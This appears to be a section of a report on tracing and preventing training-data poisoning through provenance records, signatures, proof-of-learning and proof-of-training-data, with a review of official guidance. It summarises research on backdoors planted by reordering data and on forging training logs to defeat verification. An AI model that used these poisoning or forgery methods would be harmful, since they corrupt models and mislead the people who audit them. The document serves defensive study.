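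A signed manifest makes it harder to change a dataset without being detected. The manifest lists the hashes of all the files in the dataset, and the supplier signs the list with a secret key, so anyone who changes a file would also have to forge the signature. Because of the signature, the supplier also can't easily deny having approved a file. But a careless or dishonest supplier can still sign poisoned data.

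Developers extract, filter and sometimes rewrite text before training, so the hashes of the training files won't match those of the pages a crawler saved. A log of transformations connects the two by recording the program and version used for each step, along with the hashes of the input and output. Anyone with the same input and program can then repeat the step and compare the results.

A trainer can sign a hash of a model's weights so that anyone who downloads them from a model hub can check that nobody has altered the file since the signing. If the model already had a backdoor when the trainer signed it, the signature will still be valid.

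In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021), Stokes, England and Kane propose authenticating training data and tracking its provenance, instead of training a detector to recognise poisoned examples. They propose doing the same for the training software and the finished model.

None of these records shows that a signed model came from a signed dataset. A trainer could sign a clean dataset, train on a poisoned one and sign the resulting model, and every signature would be valid. To detect this, an outsider needs evidence about the training run itself.

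### One page from crawl to checkpoint

Take the newspaper article about cars from the first section, with its false comment about one manufacturer's brakes. A careful developer could keep the following records as the page goes through the pipeline. (This is an illustration, not a description of any company's practice.)

| Stage | What the record contains | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Web address, time of the visit, hash of the saved page | The web archive |
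| Text extraction | Hash of the saved page, version of the extractor, hash of the extracted text | The developer |
| Filtering | Hash of the extracted text, version of each filter, the scores and the decision | The developer |
| Training mix | Hash of the text, number of times it appears, one hash for the whole mix | The developer |
| Training | Hash of the mix, version of the code, settings, random seed, hash of each checkpoint | The developer |
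| Release | Hash of the final weights | The developer |

Each record includes a hash from an earlier one, so an investigator can trace a newspaper page forward to a checkpoint (a copy of the model's weights saved during training) or trace the training mix back to the newspaper.

The false comment passes through every stage with valid records. If an attribution method later traces a bad answer to this text, the developer can use the records to find the original page, look for the same comment on other sites and ask the newspaper which account posted it. *Poison Forensics*, which introduced the traceback method described earlier, recommends combining traceback with provenance logs to identify where poison came from. The log would be more helpful if the extractor had noted which paragraphs came from the comment section, since otherwise the newspaper appears to be the source of everything on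 the page.

The developer can use a Merkle tree to compute the single hash for the whole mix. The developer hashes every document, hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until only one is left. To show that a particular document was in a mix of 260 million, the developer reveals only that document and 28 hashes, because 2²⁸ is about 268 million. The auditor uses them to recompute the final hash. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of all 260 million documents would take up about 8 gigabytes, far less than the text.

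### Removing sources that make the model worse

Provenance can also help find poison before a model is released. In 2017, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed grouping training data by its source, such as a sensor or a user account, and testing each group as a whole. The developer trains one model on all the untrusted data, $D$, and another without the data from source $i$, $D_i$. The method removes the source if

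$$\mathrm{acc}_T(D \setminus D_i) > \mathrm{acc}_T(D)$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_T$ is a model's accuracy on a trusted test set $T$. Testing groups avoids some of the redundancy that makes individual examples look harmless. It also requires far fewer training runs than testing every example separately.

Baracaldo and colleagues tested this on simulated devices that sent data to a simple classifier. They compared it with calibrated RONI, an existing defence that evaluates individual examples. The following are some of the accuracies they report, for a task with two classes, where guessing gives 50%:

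| Examples per device | Devices compromised | No defence | Calibrated RONI | Grouping by device | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4% | 73.5% | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 30% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 66.5% | 88.8% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 70 | 10% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
| 70 | 30% | 51.0% | 52.2% | 72.8% | 93.0% |

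Grouping helped most when the attacker controlled many devices, but the model was still much less accurate than one trained only on clean data. With 50 examples per device and 10% of devices compromised, the defence did worse than no defence. Wrongly removing a source removes all of its good data, so each mistake does more harm when the groups are larger.

The developer also needs a lot of trusted data. In one test with 1,000 training examples, the method did no better than no defence, and sometimes worse, until the trusted set had at least 120 examples. With 280, it removed nearly all of the poison's effect. In another test, which used Biggio and colleagues' attack on handwritten digits, the results levelled off at about 150 trusted examples, though the training set had only 120.

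For developers with no trusted data, Baracaldo and colleagues suggest splitting every source's data between a training set and a test set. To evaluate a source, they remove its data from both sets so that it can't influence its own evaluation. In a small simulation, removing a source's poison from the training data alone moved the classifier's boundary from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the correct value of 0. But measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the test set still contained the source's wrong labels. Removing those too raised measured accuracy to 93%. They didn't test this version against the attacks in the table.

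The method is designed for attacks that reduce overall accuracy, so it would probably miss a well-made backdoor. If one account had sent all ten poisoned emails in the spam-filter example, removing them would hardly change the filter's accuracy on a trusted test set, so the developer would have no reason to discard them.

The experiments also assumed that a compromised device sent only poison and an honest one sent none, which doesn't describe a newspaper with one false comment. Baracaldo and colleagues treated sources as independent and left attackers who control several cooperating sources to future work. On the web, where new accounts are often free, one person could easily spread the poison across many of them.

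### Proving that a training run took place

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way for trainers to show that they had done the work of training a model. They meant it to let the owner of a stolen model prove who trained it, and to let a company that paid others to train a model check their work.

The trainer keeps a log of regular checkpoints, the examples used in each step, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the next few steps with the same examples, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two only have to be close, because graphics processors introduce small random differences.

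The verifier checks short segments rather than the whole run because of these differences. Jia and colleagues repeated the full training of a small image classifier with the same starting weights and the same order of examples. The two resulting models were about 96% as far apart as unrelated models would have been. When the researchers checked one step at a time, the difference was about 0.1% of the distance between unrelated models.

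To save computing time, the verifier checks only the segments of each epoch (one full pass through the data) in which the weights changed most. Jia and colleagues reasoned that a forged log would probably contain unusually large jumps. The verifier also checks the starting weights. If they should be random, a statistical test can check whether they look random. If they came from another model, that model needs its own proof, so a developer who fine-tunes a model from a hub can't complete the chain of proofs unless the original trainer kept a log.

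*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to forge a training log with little computation when the attacker has only the finished model. In one, the attacker chooses a starting point, draws a straight line from it to the final weights, reports closely spaced points along the line as checkpoints, and claims a learning rate close to zero. When the verifier repeats the training from one of these checkpoints, the weights barely move. The next false checkpoint is also very close, so the difference between it and the verifier's result is within the margin allowed for random noise.

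This attack works even if the verifier checks every segment. With a stricter margin, the verifier might catch it but could also reject honest logs. The attacker can fill in the rest of the log with random data, so the same method would let a dishonest trainer claim to have used a clean dataset that they never used to train the model.

The other forgery works because the verifier checks only the largest weight changes. The attacker trains the model for a few segments in each epoch, using a high learning rate so that the weights change a lot, and invents the rest. In tests where the verifier checked the five largest changes per epoch, it always chose the five genuine ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can develop a provably secure version without a better understanding of how deep networks learn. They suggest requiring trainers to commit to the dataset and other information in advance.

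### Attacks that change only the order of the data

A list of training examples isn't a complete record of training, because the order matters too. Suppose a model trains on two batches, with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ at the starting weights. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the total change in its parameters is approximately

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\eta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\, g_1$$

where $H_2$ is the curvature of the loss on the second batch. Swapping the batches leaves the first term unchanged, but the second becomes $\eta^2 H_1 g_2$. Each such difference is small, but training takes many steps.

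Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed that an attacker can harm a model by reordering its training data. The attacker controls part of the system that delivers data to the model, such as the storage software or the program that shuffles the examples. The attacker trains a smaller model on the same data as it passes through, and uses that model's losses to choose a harmful order.

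On CIFAR-10, changing the order of whole batches lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 90.5% to about 79%. When individual pictures were sorted into new batches, even the best models peaked at 26% to 31%. They reached that peak in the first epoch, while the attacker was still collecting data, and then did little better than guessing. Every picture was genuine and appeared exactly once per epoch, so a hash of the dataset would have matched. The damage depends on the task, since changing the order of whole batches had almost no effect on a classifier of news articles.

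Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors without putting the trigger in any training picture. They calculated the gradient that a batch of triggered pictures would produce, then searched for ordinary pictures with a similar combined gradient. This resembles the gradient matching in *Witches' Brew*, but the attacker selects pictures instead of altering them. With full access to the model, the attack worked on up to 91% of triggered pictures on average, compared with more than 99% for ordinary poison. Without that access, it worked on 49% to 68%.

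Those figures are for a trigger that covered the whole picture. With a trigger of white lines, the success rate was at most 34%, compared with about 10% expected from an unpoisoned model. The backdoor attack also used some pictures repeatedly and left others out, so a log of the pictures in each batch could reveal it. That log would have to come from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, since compromised storage software could report the order it was supposed to use.

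Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness used to choose batches came from. The same applies to other random numbers used in training, because Goldwasser and colleagues hid a backdoor in them.

### Committing to the data before training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, try to prove which data produced a model. They call this proof-of-training-data. Their solution makes the starting weights and the order of the examples depend on the dataset, so the trainer can't choose them freely. Before training, the trainer computes a random seed

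$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_n) \circ r\big)$$

where $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the training examples, $H$ is a hash function, $\circ$ joins the hashes together, and $r$ is a number that the trainer chooses so that they can run several experiments on the same data. A public procedure turns the seed into the starting weights and the order. It also determines which examples the trainer must hold back for validation.

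If the trainer later changes even one character of the dataset, the seed and the order of the training data will be completely different. To pass off a different dataset as the real one, the trainer would need checkpoints that fit an order they never used.

The verifier recomputes the seed from the data, then checks whether the checkpoints fit the order. This relies on a tendency of language models to remember recent training examples particularly well. For an example $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, Choi and colleagues measure

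$$M(d, W) = \text{average validation loss at } W - \text{loss on } d \text{ at } W$$

This number should jump at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on $d$, then gradually fall. The verifier can test this on 1% of the examples in each segment. The verifier then repeats the training for any segment that looks suspicious, much as in proof-of-learning.

The main experiments used a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Choi and colleagues also examined published Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, whose exact data order is public. The jump was clearer in larger models. Checkpoints drawn along a straight line, as in Fang and colleagues' forgery, lacked the normal pattern of memorization. The method could also detect when a trainer had left out as little as 5% of a segment's data.

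Adding undeclared data is harder to detect because the verifier can't test the model's memory of documents the verifier has never seen. When Choi and colleagues added extra data to one training segment at a time, the memory test didn't detect it. But the extra data made the weights change more than usual, and repeating the segment confirmed that the checkpoint didn't match the declared data.

But the smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested was roughly 25 million tokens, or 5% of a segment of about 490 million. That is nearly 60 times the roughly 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoor. Choi and colleagues say their method wouldn't detect modest additions to a few segments and can't reliably spot inserted backdoors. It also misses small changes made directly to the weights.

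The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during training, so the trainer can't commit to that data in advance. For a model like Olmo 3, this would leave the last stage of post-training unverified. Choi and colleagues describe the whole procedure as a starting point without a proof of security, and expect others to look for ways to break it.

Even a perfect proof would show only that the model was trained on the declared data. If the false comment about brakes was in the dataset from the beginning, the trainer would commit to it along with the rest of the data.

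### Matching records to attacks

The right record depends on who the attacker is. In the following table, "prevents" means that someone who checks the record can reject the data or the model before using it:

| Attack | What prevents it | What helps find the culprit afterwards | What does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone buys an expired domain and changes the pictures in a dataset | Hashes from when the publisher compiled the list, checked at download | A log of which domain supplied each file, and when | A hash computed after the download; a signed model |
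| A stranger posts poisoned comments | None of these records | A log that leads back to the page and, ideally, the account | Hashes, signatures, proof-of-training-data |
| A contractor supplies poisoned examples | Grouping by source, but only if the poison lowers accuracy | The contractor's signed manifest | A matching hash; proof-of-training-data |
| Someone inside the pipeline reorders the data | A committed seed, if the trainer checks the order that the model receives | A log of each batch, kept outside the compromised system | A hash of the dataset |
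| The trainer secretly adds data | Proof-of-training-data, but only for large additions | The trainer's signature on the model | Hashes and logs of the declared data alone |

The table applies only if people check the records. A developer may be reluctant to check them if that would mean discarding most of the images, as with CC3M.

A signature can discourage a contractor who expects to work in the industry again, but it doesn't prove guilt. The contractor might have used a language model to write the examples without knowing that the model had passed on a hidden preference, as in Phantom Transfer. Records of synthetic data should therefore identify the model that generated the data and include the prompts.

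A dishonest trainer's signature is even less useful. It shows who released the model, but an investigator who suspects a backdoor still has to find it, and the trainer can then claim that the backdoor came from a stranger's data.

### Official guidance and the law

The US cybersecurity agency CISA released *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, on 22 May 2025. The guidance is aimed at defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, according to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

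It recommends that organisations hash datasets, sign the original versions and have whoever makes a change sign the revised version. It also recommends logging where data came from in a signed, append-only database, where people can add entries but can't alter old ones without detection. If someone crops a picture, for example, the new version gets its own entry.

The guidance recommends content credentials, which are signed information about a file's origin and editing history. It doesn't claim that provenance records make data trustworthy, and it quotes a warning that content credentials can't show whether the content is true. It also recommends that organisations check datasets for malicious material "as much as possible" before using them, but the failures of data filters described earlier suggest that these checks may not catch much.

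Organisations that buy data or models should also consider requiring suppliers to certify that the data or models are free from *known* compromised data. A supplier who has never looked for poison could honestly sign such a certificate, so a buyer would learn more by asking which checks the supplier carried out and what those checks could have found.

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a public tool for signing models. The tool lists the hashes of a model's files and signs the list. Like any model signature, this protects the files after the trainer has finished with them.

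The EU's AI Act goes further than guidance by creating legal duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 10 requires providers to manage their training data properly, including by considering how they collected it and where it came from. Article 15 requires suitable protection against attacks, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Neither article requires a particular kind of hash, signature or proof.

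These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

Developers have been slow to volunteer verifiable claims about their data. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) reported that developers could in theory make such claims, but usually made general statements that nobody could check. Olmo 3, whose data and code are open, is an exception.

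### Objections about cost and privacy

Hashes and signatures take little computing, so most of the overhead comes from verifying training. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3% as much computing as the original training run, but this excludes repeating any segments. Their GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so repeating one would add more than 5%. Storing checkpoints adds less of a burden, because developers already save them during large training runs.

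A verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run, which may be impractical if the trainer used a very expensive or specialised computer. Choi and colleagues suggest that the trainer could rerun a chosen segment, saving checkpoints more often. The verifier would then check a smaller part of that segment, and the two could repeat the process until the part was small enough for the verifier to reproduce.

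Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, considers using proof-of-learning to check that developers trained only on the trust's data. It warns that, for commercial reasons, companies may not want to reveal their training records and weights. Choi and colleagues' method requires both, along with the code and data.

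Jia and colleagues' partial answer is to publish only hashes at first and reveal the data if a verifier asks for it. How much the verifier then sees depends on how often the model went through the data. If the verifier checks $Q$ segments of $k$ steps in each epoch of $S$ steps, the expected share of the dataset they will see after $E$ epochs is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{Qk}{S}\right)^{E}$$

Jia and colleagues trained their image classifiers for 200 epochs of 390 steps each. Checking one 12-step segment per epoch would cover only about 3% of the training but would reveal 99.8% of the pictures. For a language model that went through its data once, checking the same share of the training would reveal only about 3% of the data.

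Choi and colleagues suggest keeping the data and weights on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. The verifier would receive only hashes outside the cluster. In principle, a cryptographic proof could let the verifier confirm that training was done correctly without repeating it, but in 2023 Choi and colleagues considered such proofs far too slow to be practical.

Provenance records can also reduce the privacy of the people who wrote the data. A log that helps a developer find whoever posted a poisoned comment also identifies everyone who posted an ordinary one. The developer could leave account names with the website and ask for them only during an investigation, but the website may have deleted them by then.

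Deleting training data causes a similar problem. The joint guidance recommends an append-only database but accepts that organisations may need to delete old material, and privacy law may require them to. A developer can delete a document and keep its hash as evidence that the document was in the training set, but if the model later misbehaves, nobody can inspect the deleted text or calculate its attribution score.
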